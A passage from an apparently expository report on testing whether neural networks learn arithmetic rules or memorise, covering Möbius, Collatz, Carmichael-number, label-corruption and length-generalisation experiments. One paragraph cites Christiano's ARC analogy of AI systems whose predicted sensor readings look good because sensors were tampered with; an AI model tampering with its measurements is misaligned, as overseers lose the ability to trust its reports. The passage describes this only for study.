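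Lowry-Duda tested whether the networks did this by training new ones on related tasks. The new networks could not recover a number from its remainders modulo the first ten primes, or tell whether it was in the lower half of the range. They also did poorly at finding its remainder modulo 4, and no better than chance at finding its remainder modulo 3 from the other remainders. When he replaced the first hundred primes with the second hundred, which start at 547, the networks could no longer predict squarefreeness.

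This last failure suggested that the small primes mattered most. Lowry-Duda trained a network on only the remainders modulo 2 and 3, and it scored 70.1%. Most of the gain comes from the parity rule, which classifies odd numbers as squarefree and even numbers as not squarefree, and scores 70.3%. The rule works because a squarefree number is twice as likely to be odd as even. Doubling an odd squarefree number gives an even one, and every even squarefree number is twice an odd one. So there are as many even squarefree numbers up to X as odd ones up to X/2, which is about half the number of odd ones up to X.

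The remainder modulo 3 does not change the best guess for any number. Lowry-Duda calculated that even the remainders modulo 25 primes raise the best possible score only to 70.34%. The extra remainders help only in rare cases, such as odd multiples of 105, about 44% of which are squarefree.

Although the scores agree, the full network's errors do not match those of the parity rule. The network classified 63% of 20,000 test numbers as squarefree, but only about half of all numbers are odd, so it must have classified at least about a quarter of the even numbers as squarefree. The parity rule correctly classifies 67% of the squarefree numbers and 76% of the others, whereas the network correctly classified 78% and 59%.

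This is probably because some errors barely lower the score. An even number with no small odd prime factor is squarefree almost exactly half the time, so either answer is about equally likely to be right. The network probably used several remainders, but those beyond parity hardly improved its score.

For the Möbius function, all the gain came from recognising zeros. The networks did not consistently tell +1 from −1, and when Lowry-Duda removed all numbers whose Möbius value is 0, accuracy was about 50%. He set the challenge of training a model that distinguishes the two signs more than 51% of the time, using inputs that a computer can calculate quickly.

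Pozdnyakov (2026) proves a theorem consistent with this failure in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*. It covers fully connected networks whose inputs are either remainders modulo many primes or digits in a prime base, each encoded as a point on a circle. The networks are trained by gradient descent with added noise, and the number of steps and the precision can grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs. For large enough inputs, such a network almost never does noticeably better than one that always outputs 0.

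This theorem, unlike those about parity, concerns a single fixed function. Pozdnyakov gets around the earlier obstacle by assuming that rotating the points on their circles makes no difference to training. A network that could learn μ would then learn all its rotated versions equally well, and Pozdnyakov proves that these have too little in common with any one function for that to be possible. The assumption doesn't hold for transformers that learn their own encoding of the digits, so the theorem does not cover Lowry-Duda's networks, although Pozdnyakov expects that they can't learn μ either.

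Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026) prove in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory* that any method that can learn every function in a certain class containing μ needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the range. But μ alone could be easier to learn than the whole class.

### Collatz steps with the wrong loop length

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves the current number n if it is even or replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) studies what it calls the long Collatz step, which starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again.

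Starting from 35, the first loop gives 53 and then 80. The second loop gives 40, 20, 10 and 5. The answer is 5, and the loop lengths are 2 and 4. A formula gives the same result: if the lengths are k and k′, the answer is

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′,

which here is (81 − 1)/16 = 5.

The loop lengths depend only on the last binary digits of n. The number of ones at the right-hand end gives k, so 35 (100011 in binary) has k = 2. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 digits determine both lengths. They also show that each pair of lengths occurs for 1/2^(k + k′) of all odd numbers, so longer loops are rarer.

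Fifty-six networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, were trained on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12. Accuracy on new numbers ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It was at least 88% in every even base except 38, where it was about 83%, and below 80% in most odd bases.

Accuracy rose in sudden jumps, and networks in different bases stopped at the same levels. The loop lengths explain the levels. At each jump, a network learned almost perfectly all the inputs with a new pair of lengths:

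| Pairs (k, k′) learned | Share of odd numbers | Some bases that stopped near this level |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 3 |
| also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 |
| also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3% | 5, 13, 19 |
| also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 |

The networks for bases 15 and 17 each scored about 82%. On the same 100,000 test numbers, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955, so they disagreed on only 2,048, even though they received quite different digits for the same number. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the errors came from chance or from stored training examples.

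The wrong answers show what the networks did with inputs outside the classes they had learned. By the published pattern, the base-27 network should treat 35 as follows. For k = 2 it has learned loops of up to two halvings, so it calculates 80 correctly, halves twice and answers 20, four times the right answer. The base-11 network has learned only one halving and should answer 40. (Almost all training numbers were far larger than 35, so this only illustrates the pattern.)

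Charton and Narayanan found this in the odd bases. The right answer is always odd, yet a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even. About three quarters of its errors were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2. When k itself was too large, the networks usually calculated as if k were the largest value they had learned and k′ were 1. Overall, in more than 90% of failures, the networks did the right calculation with the wrong loop length.

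In even bases the pattern is the same but less tidy. The last digit in an even base shows whether a number is odd or even, and the networks learned that answers end in an odd digit. When halving too few times would have given an even answer, they usually gave a nearby odd number instead. In base 26, the two numbers usually differed by 1, 13 or 169.

Even the best networks have not learned the whole procedure. The base-24 network made only 243 errors on 100,000 random inputs, but it was wrong on every input with k of 11 or more. Only one odd number in 1,024 has that many ones at the end, so this failure barely affects accuracy on random inputs.

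Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learned real mathematical properties of the problem but no general algorithm, which is what this report calls a partial rule. They add that ordinary software has limits too, since many programs work only with numbers of up to 32 or 64 binary digits. That comparison is generous to the networks, because they fail on numbers within their training range.

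Charton and Narayanan think the arithmetic was easier to learn than the length of the loops. But a network may use information that it cannot learn to output directly. When the researchers trained networks to output only k and k′, those in odd bases always output 1 and 1, and their accuracy stayed at 25%. In base 46, accuracy was about 56%, compared with 89% for the full calculation. Networks also failed to learn to convert numbers from odd bases into binary, although their errors on the Collatz task depend on binary endings. How they recognise these endings is unknown.

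Changing the training distribution did not help as it had with GCDs. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common, accuracy fell almost to zero in the odd bases and did not improve in most even bases.

### Repeated examples can help a network learn the rule

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that repeating training examples can encourage a network to learn a rule rather than memorise the examples. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters on GCDs and varied only the number of distinct examples, keeping the total amount of training the same.

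After about a billion training examples, networks that never received the same example twice got 27 of the 100 GCDs right on average. Networks that received 25 million distinct examples, about 42 times each, got 62 right. The test pairs were new in both cases, so recalling stored answers cannot explain the improvement. The benefit disappeared when there were too few distinct examples. Networks with one million stopped at 21 GCDs and began to overfit, meaning they kept improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones.

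The contrast was greater for multiplication modulo 67, where the network multiplies two numbers of up to one million and gives the remainder after division by 67. After training on 600 million examples, each seen once, every network answered 0 every time and scored about 3%. With 50 million distinct examples, each repeated about 12 times, 7 of 25 networks reached 99% accuracy. With 10 million or fewer distinct examples, none learned the task.

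Repeating a small part of the data was enough. In one GCD experiment, a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed random set of 50,000, and the rest were new. The networks got 67 GCDs right on average, compared with 25 when all examples were new. Choosing the repeated examples carefully made little difference, but each small batch had to mix repeated examples with new ones.

Charton and Kempe do not know how the networks benefit from an example that returns only once in 200,000. A later paper, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), studies a simpler task in which only one position in the input matters. The network improves little until it finds that position, and repetition can help it do so sooner. A network that fails after a single pass through fresh data may still be able to learn the task.

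### Carmichael numbers as a test of mechanism

The Fermat test's signature is the easiest to miss of all the signatures for primality. The test accepts both primes and Carmichael numbers, but for different reasons. By Korselt's criterion, which *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2024) uses in its search, a composite n is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime appears twice among its factors and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. A prime satisfies the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number satisfies it through a coincidence among several factors.

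Paul Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses this as a model of a problem with AI systems that predict sensor readings. The readings may look good because the outcome is good or because someone has tampered with the sensors, and checking only the readings cannot show which.

He also points out that searching can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number that passes the Fermat test with every base, and searches for one above 2 that is the sum of two positive cubes. No real prime above 2 is such a sum, because a³ + b³ = (a + b)(a² − ab + b²). Every result will therefore be a Carmichael number, starting with 1,729 = 1³ + 12³, even though almost every random number that passes the Fermat test is prime.

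Pinch (1998), in *The Carmichael numbers up to 10^16*, lists all of them in that range:

| Up to | Carmichael numbers | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 43 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10^9 | 646 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 10^12 | 8,241 | 1 in 121 million |
| 10^16 | 246,683 | 1 in 41 billion |

Shallue and Webster confirmed these counts independently and extended the search to 10^22, where the total is 49,679,870.

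A held-out test of one million random numbers up to 10^16 has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including a Carmichael number. A network that had learned the Fermat test would therefore almost certainly score 100%, and making the test ten times larger would hardly change this. But a researcher can instead test the network on Pinch's list of the 246,683 Carmichael numbers in this range. A network that applies the Fermat test with many bases would get nearly all of them wrong, while one that applies a test that works for every number would get them all right.

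If the network used only one base, we could identify that base from its errors. With base 2, the Fermat test accepts the composite number 341 and rejects 91, which is also composite, and with base 3 it does the reverse.

A network can reject most Carmichael numbers by dividing by small primes, so these numbers alone can't show which rule it has learned. Pinch counts them by their smallest prime factor, and 217,542 of those up to 10^16 have a factor below 100. A network that divides by every prime below 100 would accept the other 29,141, including 9,585,921,133,193,329, whose smallest factor is 174,763. A network that combines this division with the Fermat test would accept the same 29,141. Products of two large primes distinguish the two networks, because the first accepts them and the second rejects nearly all of them.

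Carmichael numbers also have unusual remainders. About 87% of those up to 10^16 end in 1 in decimal, and almost 99% leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, while only about a quarter of primes have each property. If the training set included some Carmichael numbers, a network could learn to reject others by their remainders and wrongly reject many primes as well. A fair test would therefore compare Carmichael numbers with primes and ordinary composites of similar size that have the same last digit and remainder modulo 12.

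## Changing the labels: random, corrupted, offset and transformed

Besides studying a trained network's errors, researchers can change the labels before training and compare how well the same kind of network learns each version. If the network fits meaningless labels as easily as real ones, a perfect score on the real training set isn't evidence that it has learned a rule.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment with random labels in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They gave each photograph a random class and trained standard image networks with the same settings they used for the real labels. One network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% on the training photographs with either set of labels. On new photographs, it scored 85.8%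 after training on the real labels and 9.8% after training on the random ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

The networks had more than enough parameters to memorise the random CIFAR-10 labels, which contain only about a tenth of a bit per parameter, well below the capacities given earlier.

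Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n inputs of d values each. The network first combines each input's d values into one number, which places the inputs at different points on a line. Each of the n units then adds a bend to the output just before one of these points. From left to right, each bend gives the next point its label without changing the output at earlier points. For a million 40-bit numbers, this takes 2,000,040 parameters, whether the labels mark primes or are random.

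One traditional explanation for why neural networks do well on new data was that training can reach only fairly simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such a limit would have caused high training error on random labels. Fitting the training labels perfectly also doesn't determine how well a network does on new data. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove that for almost any source of data, some network with only about √N parameters fits all N training labels and still generalises poorly. They also give a procedure that, with enough examples, builds a network that fits every label and generalises well.

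Networks may learn real labels differently from random ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for one pass through the data. With real images, the network got many examples right in nearly every run or wrong in nearly every run. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. If the network simply stored each example, all of them would be about equally hard to learn, so the easy ones must share patterns. Enlarging the training set also lengthened training much more when some images were noise, because a new real example often fits a pattern the network has already learned.

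The same comparison on primes would detect a partial rule. The network would probably classify even numbers easily in every run, but that would not be evidence that it can classify an odd number such as 1,000,001.

Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tests for memorisation in networks trained on real labels. He records the values in the network's last hidden layer for each training image, shuffles the labels, and trains a simpler classifier to predict the shuffled labels from these values. He then tests that classifier on slightly altered copies of the training images. If it beats chance, he concludes that the network has memorised, since the shuffled labels can be predicted only from details of individual images. However, a classifier trained on the raw pixels would probably beat chance too, so the method measures how much of this detail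 the last hidden layer retains, and the network may not use it. The method also does not suit primes, because changing one digit of a number changes its factors and often its label.

### False labels alongside a true rule

Corrupting only some of the labels lets researchers measure storage and rule-following in the same network. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 97, in which 60 + 50 gives 13. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and gave 35% of those pairs random labels, about 1,600 of which were false. A network with 500 hidden units learned nearly all the training labels, including the false ones, and was still nearly 100% accurate on unseen pairs. It must have stored the false labels, since addition could not produce them, and followed a rule to answer the pairs it had not seen.

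Regularisation changes the balance. Two common forms are weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Doshi and colleagues distinguish these outcomes:

| Outcome | Gives the false labels back | Right on unseen pairs | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No regularisation |
| Partial inversion | Some of them | Yes | Moderate weight decay, or plenty of training data |
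| Full inversion | No | Yes | Stronger weight decay |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Very few examples or very many false labels |
| Forgetting or confusion | No | No | Extreme weight decay or dropout |

In full inversion, training accuracy settles near 65%, well below the accuracy on unseen pairs, because the network outputs the true sum even where the training label is wrong. A network can therefore have learned the correct rule even if its training accuracy is imperfect.

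In networks that solve modular addition, each unit's weights follow a regular wave across the possible inputs. Doshi and colleagues then used this to separate the two parts, scoring each unit by how close its weights come to a single wave. The score is the sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths divided by the square of the sum of their squares, so it is 1 if one wave has all the strength and 1/97 if 97 waves share it equally. When they removed the lowest-scoring units first, accuracy on the false labels fell and accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Removing the highest-scoring units first had the opposite effect.

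The separation is less clean in other networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used addition modulo 113 and ordinary ReLU units, whereas Doshi and colleagues had mostly used units that square their input. Removing units gave only limited improvement. Keeping every unit but reducing its weights to their strongest wave worked far better. With 80% false labels, the unfiltered network's answers were poor, but the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs. The rule was spread across many units and mixed with the stored labels.

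Liu and Lu designed this filter around a known solution, but it does not supply the rule itself. The solution depends on how the waves line up, and the filter does not shift them. Each unit has one wave for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and the output wave's shift must equal the sum of the input waves' shifts. The trained networks approximately met this condition.

Liu and Lu spread the false labels evenly over the 112 wrong sums, which makes learning the rule from 80% false labels less surprising. Each training pair had a 20% chance of being labelled with the right sum and only a 0.7% chance of being labelled with any particular wrong one. Primality has only two labels, so false ones interfere more with learning. Flipping half of them at random would leave no information, and flipping 80% would teach the network to call primes composite. For numbers up to 10^12, flipping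 just 4% would put more composites than primes among the numbers labelled prime.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tracked how a network learns false labels. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, replacing 5% of the answers with ones that were wrong in every digit. By step 4,000 the network almost always gave the correct answers to the mislabelled sums, although its training data had never included those answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the false answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while remaining almost perfect on new sums.

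Liu and Lu, by contrast, found that early in training their networks fitted false labels somewhat sooner than true ones, and the same happened with images of handwritten digits. They suggest that when every update uses the whole training set, a false label can produce a larger correction than a true one. The order in which a network fits its examples seems to depend on the task and the training procedure, so it is an unreliable guide to whether the network will learn a rule.

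In Du and colleagues' finished network, the true sum was still partly present before the false answer appeared. Just before the last layer, they could read off the true first digit for about half of the falsely labelled examples, and the false first digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were almost 0% and almost 100%. (Adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry would also give the true first digit about half the time, so the calculation may have been incomplete at that point.)

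The false answers came from small changes to units that already took part in addition. One unit responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training set labelled 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After the network memorised this label, the unit's value for that one example fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. A primality network could store exceptions in a similar way, by slightly changing units that test for small divisors, so finding those units would not prove that the network follows the divisor rule on every training number.

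### Offset labels for primality

Another way to change the labels is to shift them. With offset labels, the label of n records whether n + c is prime, for some fixed c. If c = 2, the label of 9 is "prime" because 11 is prime, and the label of 7 is "composite" because 9 is composite. The share of primes stays almost the same, and so does the arithmetic behind the labels, apart from one addition. A researcher would train networks at several values of c, and also on a random relabelling with the same share of positive labels. The three explanations then predict different results:

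| Explanation | Training speed | Unseen numbers | Transfer from c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The same at every c as on random labels | No better than the base-rate guess | No more help than earlier training on random labels |
| Partial rule | Faster than on random labels until only the exceptions remain | The same moderate score at every c | Depends on the remainders of c modulo the rule's divisors |
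| General test | Faster than on random labels, up to a perfect fit | Nearly perfect at every c | Fast, if the network can learn to add c before the test |

Training faster on prime labels than on random labels is weak evidence that a network has learned a method for testing primality. A network that rejects multiples of 2, 3 and 5 has about a third less to memorise, so it should fit the prime labels sooner even if it learns nothing else about primality. A stricter control would label n "composite" whenever 2, 3 or 5 divides n + c and shuffle only the remaining labels. If a network fitted the real labels no faster than these control labels, its speed would not be evidence that it had learned anything beyond divisibility by 2, 3 and 5.

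A partial rule can also do well on unseen numbers at every c, because changing c, like changing Lee and Kim's starting point, only shifts the repeating pattern of multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Researchers therefore need to score the network on numbers for which n + c has no small factor. Near 10^12, about 12% of numbers have no prime factor below 100, and about 30% of these are prime. If the test set contains equal numbers of these primes and composites, a network that divides only by primes below 100 gives every number the same answer and scores 50%. Raising the limit in steps would show where the network stops scoring above 50%. A network that added c and applied the Fermat test would still pass, so the test set should also include inputs for which n + c is a Carmichael number, such as n = 561 − c.

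Transfer can be informative even before any retraining. Suppose a researcher trains a network at c = 0 and then scores its answers against the labels for c = 30. Since n and n + 30 leave the same remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5, a network that divides only by these primes does as well as before. A network with a general test does badly, because it still tests n itself. The table gives the share of the primes n + c, near 10^12, for which each network would answer "prime" without retraining. (The figures for the general test rely on a conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood about how often two numbers a fixed distance apart are both prime.)

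| Network trained at c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 2, 3 and 5 | 0% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Divides by every prime below 100 | 0% | 16% | 42% |
| General test | 0% | 5% | 13% |

A high score at c = 30 without retraining would therefore count against a general test.

Lee and Kim's runs from 10^8 and 10^12 seem to amount to tests with offset labels, but the researchers trained each network from scratch, had no random-label control and did not separately score numbers without small factors. None of the other primality experiments described above used the full design.

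### Identifying a procedure by what it speeds up

Transfer might distinguish procedures that give identical answers on every input. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result, and its answers would be the same either way.

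Morrison and colleagues argue that the speed at which a network learns a new task can show whether it computes 2x + 2 by doubling first or by adding 1 first. A network that doubles first needs one change to compute 4x + 2, multiplying by 4 instead of 2, and two changes to compute 4x + 4. A network that adds 1 first needs one change to compute 4x + 4, because it equals 4(x + 1), and two to compute 4x + 2. The researchers retrained each network on six such pairs of tasks and classified it only if its learning speeds favoured the same procedure in at least five pairs. They classified 13 networks as doubling first and 54 as adding first, and left 33 unclassified.

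If each pair were an independent coin toss, only about 22 of the 100 networks would meet the criterion. But the six pairs are very similar (for example, 8x + 2 against 8x + 8), so a network that is faster on one is likely to be faster on the others for the same reason. Networks therefore differ consistently in what they learn quickly, but this does not necessarily mean that they use two different procedures. Morrison and colleagues could not predict the classification from the networks' accuracy, and they learned little from comparing the networks' activity and weights.

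Morrison and colleagues also built a tiny network by hand that clearly doubles its input first. With ordinary gradient training it learned 4x + 2 faster, as expected. When they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, although the starting network was the same. They describe this as a dilemma, because either learning speed sometimes identifies the wrong procedure or a network's procedure depends partly on how it would learn. The first reading is more natural for anyone who wants to know how a network reaches its present answers.

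The method could still be useful for primality, where the candidate procedures differ more. After training a network on primes, a researcher could retrain it to recognise multiples of 3, then of 5, 7, 11 and so on. If it had learned to divide only by 2, 3 and 5, it should have a head start on 3 and 5 but not on 7 or 11. The comparison would need control networks first trained on random labels, because any earlier training can change how fast a network learns.

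### Arithmetic with altered rules

Retraining a large language model on shuffled labels would be very expensive, but anyone can change the task in the prompt. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed 11 tasks and tested the early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, because 5 + 6 is eleven, which leaves 2 and carries 1. Others included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1.

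All four models generally did much worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for code to draw objects upside down, the share of valid programs fell from 99% to 62%. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16 but did not close it. The models are now several generations old, but such scores are hard to interpret for any model.

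A model can fail an altered task because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with simpler questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, and GPT-4 usually answered them correctly. The altered task may also be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10, and familiarity explains this more easily than difficulty does.

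A clear effect of familiarity does not prove memorisation. Levesque's Book B, the pamphlet on carrying, describes how to add decimal numbers without storing their sums. Someone who followed it in base 9 would get every sum with a carry wrong. Failure in base 9 can therefore show that a procedure is tied to base 10, but not that the model answers decimal sums from stored pairs.

As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues take this as a further sign of memorisation, reasoning that longer sums are no harder for a model that has stored the answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and training text is unlikely to contain most of their sums, so a well-practised procedure for decimal addition seems a better explanation. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist,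 partly because models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones.

Later models have handled some altered rules well. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models on off-by-one addition. The models see examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then have to complete 3 + 3, where the expected answer is 7. With numbers up to 999 and eight examples, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion) were nearly perfect. The right answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

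Ye and colleagues then looked for the source of the extra 1 in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the examples showed ordinary or off-by-one sums. They copied internal values from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run, one attention head at a time. An attention head is a component that carries information between positions in the text. If copying a head's values moved the answer from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped to add the 1.

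They found three groups of heads and interpret them as follows. At each example's answer, the first group registers the difference between the expected sum and the one given. At the final equals sign, the second group retrieves this difference and applies it to the new sum. The third group, in the last two layers, combines the results. Within the second group, one head raises the score of the number after the ordinary sum, another lowers the score of the number before it, and a third raises the scores of all larger digits.

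With 16 examples, the model answered 86% of the off-by-one sums correctly. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with those from the ordinary run, the model scored 0% and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The model had therefore kept its normal addition and applied a correction inferred from the examples. The same six heads also contributed when the task was to add 2, shift the letters of multiple-choice answers, shift letters of the alphabet by two places, or add in base 8.

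Base 8 shows the limits of this mechanism. If the last digits add up to less than 8, the decimal answer is already right, as in 60 + 16 = 76. If they add up to 8 or 9, both digits of the answer must change: 13 + 35 is 48 in decimal but 50 in base 8. If they add up to 10 or more, only the last digit changes: 25 + 16 is 41 in decimal and 43 in base 8. Ye and colleagues gave the model 100 problems of each kind, each with 32 examples:

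| Last digits add up to | Correct | Left as the decimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | 14 | 83 |

The errors are better evidence against the earlier objection than the score is, because the wrong answers are mostly correct decimal sums. The model can add, but it usually fails to apply a correction that only some problems need, and this would not be clear from its overall score. If the last digits are random, 56% of the problems need no correction, so a model that ignored the new base would score about 56%. At the rates in the table, this model would score about 59%.

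## Inputs larger or longer than those in training

An out-of-range test is stricter than a held-out test because many procedures that agree on every short input disagree on longer ones. Suppose a network trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits can carry a digit at most 20 places to the left. It passes every held-out test, since no sum in that range needs a longer carry, but it fails on some sums of 30-digit numbers.

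This network has not memorised its training sums, so failing an out-of-range test does not prove memorisation. A crude rule can also outscore a much better procedure on such a test. The two-layer network described earlier tests primality exactly up to 10^12, but it has inputs for only 40 binary digits and cannot receive a longer number. The rule "composite if the last decimal digit is even or 5" works equally well at every length.

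Training can also leave some of a network's weights untrained. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book by the psychologist Gary Marcus, gives an early example, which *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) cites. Networks that learned to tell whether two even binary numbers were equal could not do the same for odd ones. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, and gradient training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights attached to that digit never moved from their random starting values. The same happens to the weights attached to the leading digits when every training number is so short that those digits are always 0.

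### The Neural GPU

The best-known early success was the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. It places the input symbols in a grid and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so the network does more computation on longer numbers without needing new weights.

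Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, with about 10,000 examples for each length. They compared it with two networks that read one symbol at a time, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. For addition, the results were:

| Binary digits in each number | Neural GPU | Network with a stack for memory | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
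| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also scored 100% on multiplication at 2,000 digits. The reported scores came from the best of 729 runs with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few runs worked at that length.

A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found sums on which such networks failed. In these sums, a carry passes through many columns. For example, when 1111 and 0001 are added in binary, the last column is 1 + 1 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The next column is 1 + 0 plus the carry, which is 10 again, and so on to the left end, giving 10000. If the second number were 0000, the answer would be 1111, so changing a single digit at the right end changes every digit of the answer.

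Random binary sums rarely contain long carries. A carry passes through a column only if it has one 1 and one 0, as half of all columns do. Two 0s stop the carry, and two 1s start a new one whether or not a carry arrives. The probability that a carry passes through the next 20 columns is 2^−20, or about one in a million. Such a carry occurs in about one in 52,000 random sums of 100-digit binary numbers and one in 2,100 sums of 2,000-digit numbers.

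Price and colleagues trained networks that were right on more than 99% of long random sums but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. After long carries were added to the training set, whose numbers had 20 digits, the networks usually handled carries of 20 places but still not 30. Stored answers could not account for their success on long random sums, so the networks had learned a partial rule.

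Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition, changing only the random seed. For 94% of them, the error rate passed 50% at carries of 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5% didn't pass that rate until carries of at least 33 digits, and the best network didn't until 112. One network's failure is therefore weak evidence about what others of the same design can learn.

One multiplication network made errors on fewer than 1% of pairs of random 100-digit decimal numbers, and it correctly multiplied 2 by 2. But it got the wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, a pattern that a random test would almost never include.

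In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made training the Neural GPU much more reliable. All their trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than the training examples. But a model could have an error rate that low on random sums and still fail on every long carry.

### Short programs and digit positions

Transformers process all the symbols of an input in parallel, so they need separate information about the symbols' order. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will generalise on to longer inputs. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, and its programs can compare positions or move to the next one but cannot do other arithmetic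 on them.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a language designed for transformers, solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono's learner similarly picks the shortest network that fits its data, but Zhou and colleagues measure the length of a RASP-L program instead.

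Networks generalised to longer inputs on four tasks with short programs. On one of these, counting from one number to another, networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150. The networks did not generalise to longer inputs on three tasks for which the researchers could find no simple program. One was addition, where accuracy was no better than chance on inputs at least five symbols longer than those in training. Untrained positions can't explain this, because the researchers shifted the training examples so that every position was trained.

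According to the conjecture, the format causes the failure instead. A network that writes the leading digit of a sum first must already have worked out all the carries, and it must do arithmetic on positions to find which digits to add together. Zhou and colleagues therefore labelled digits of the same place value with the same letter and had the network write the last digit first. They tested it on sums with the longest possible carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums of this kind.

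Networks given the letters, with digits in the usual order, could add longer random numbers but failed when the carries were longer than any in training. The researchers then built a training set by first choosing the length of the carry, with every length equally likely, and then generating a sum with a carry of that length. Networks trained on this set also succeeded on the hardest sums with digits in the usual order.

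These experiments support the conjecture, but it is hard to apply to new tasks because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the networks' weights carry out the programs they wrote.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, changed only how the network receives each digit's position. Each digit gets a trained list of numbers based on its place within its own number, so all units digits share one list and all tens digits share another. During training, the count of places starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so even short numbers train the lists for later places.

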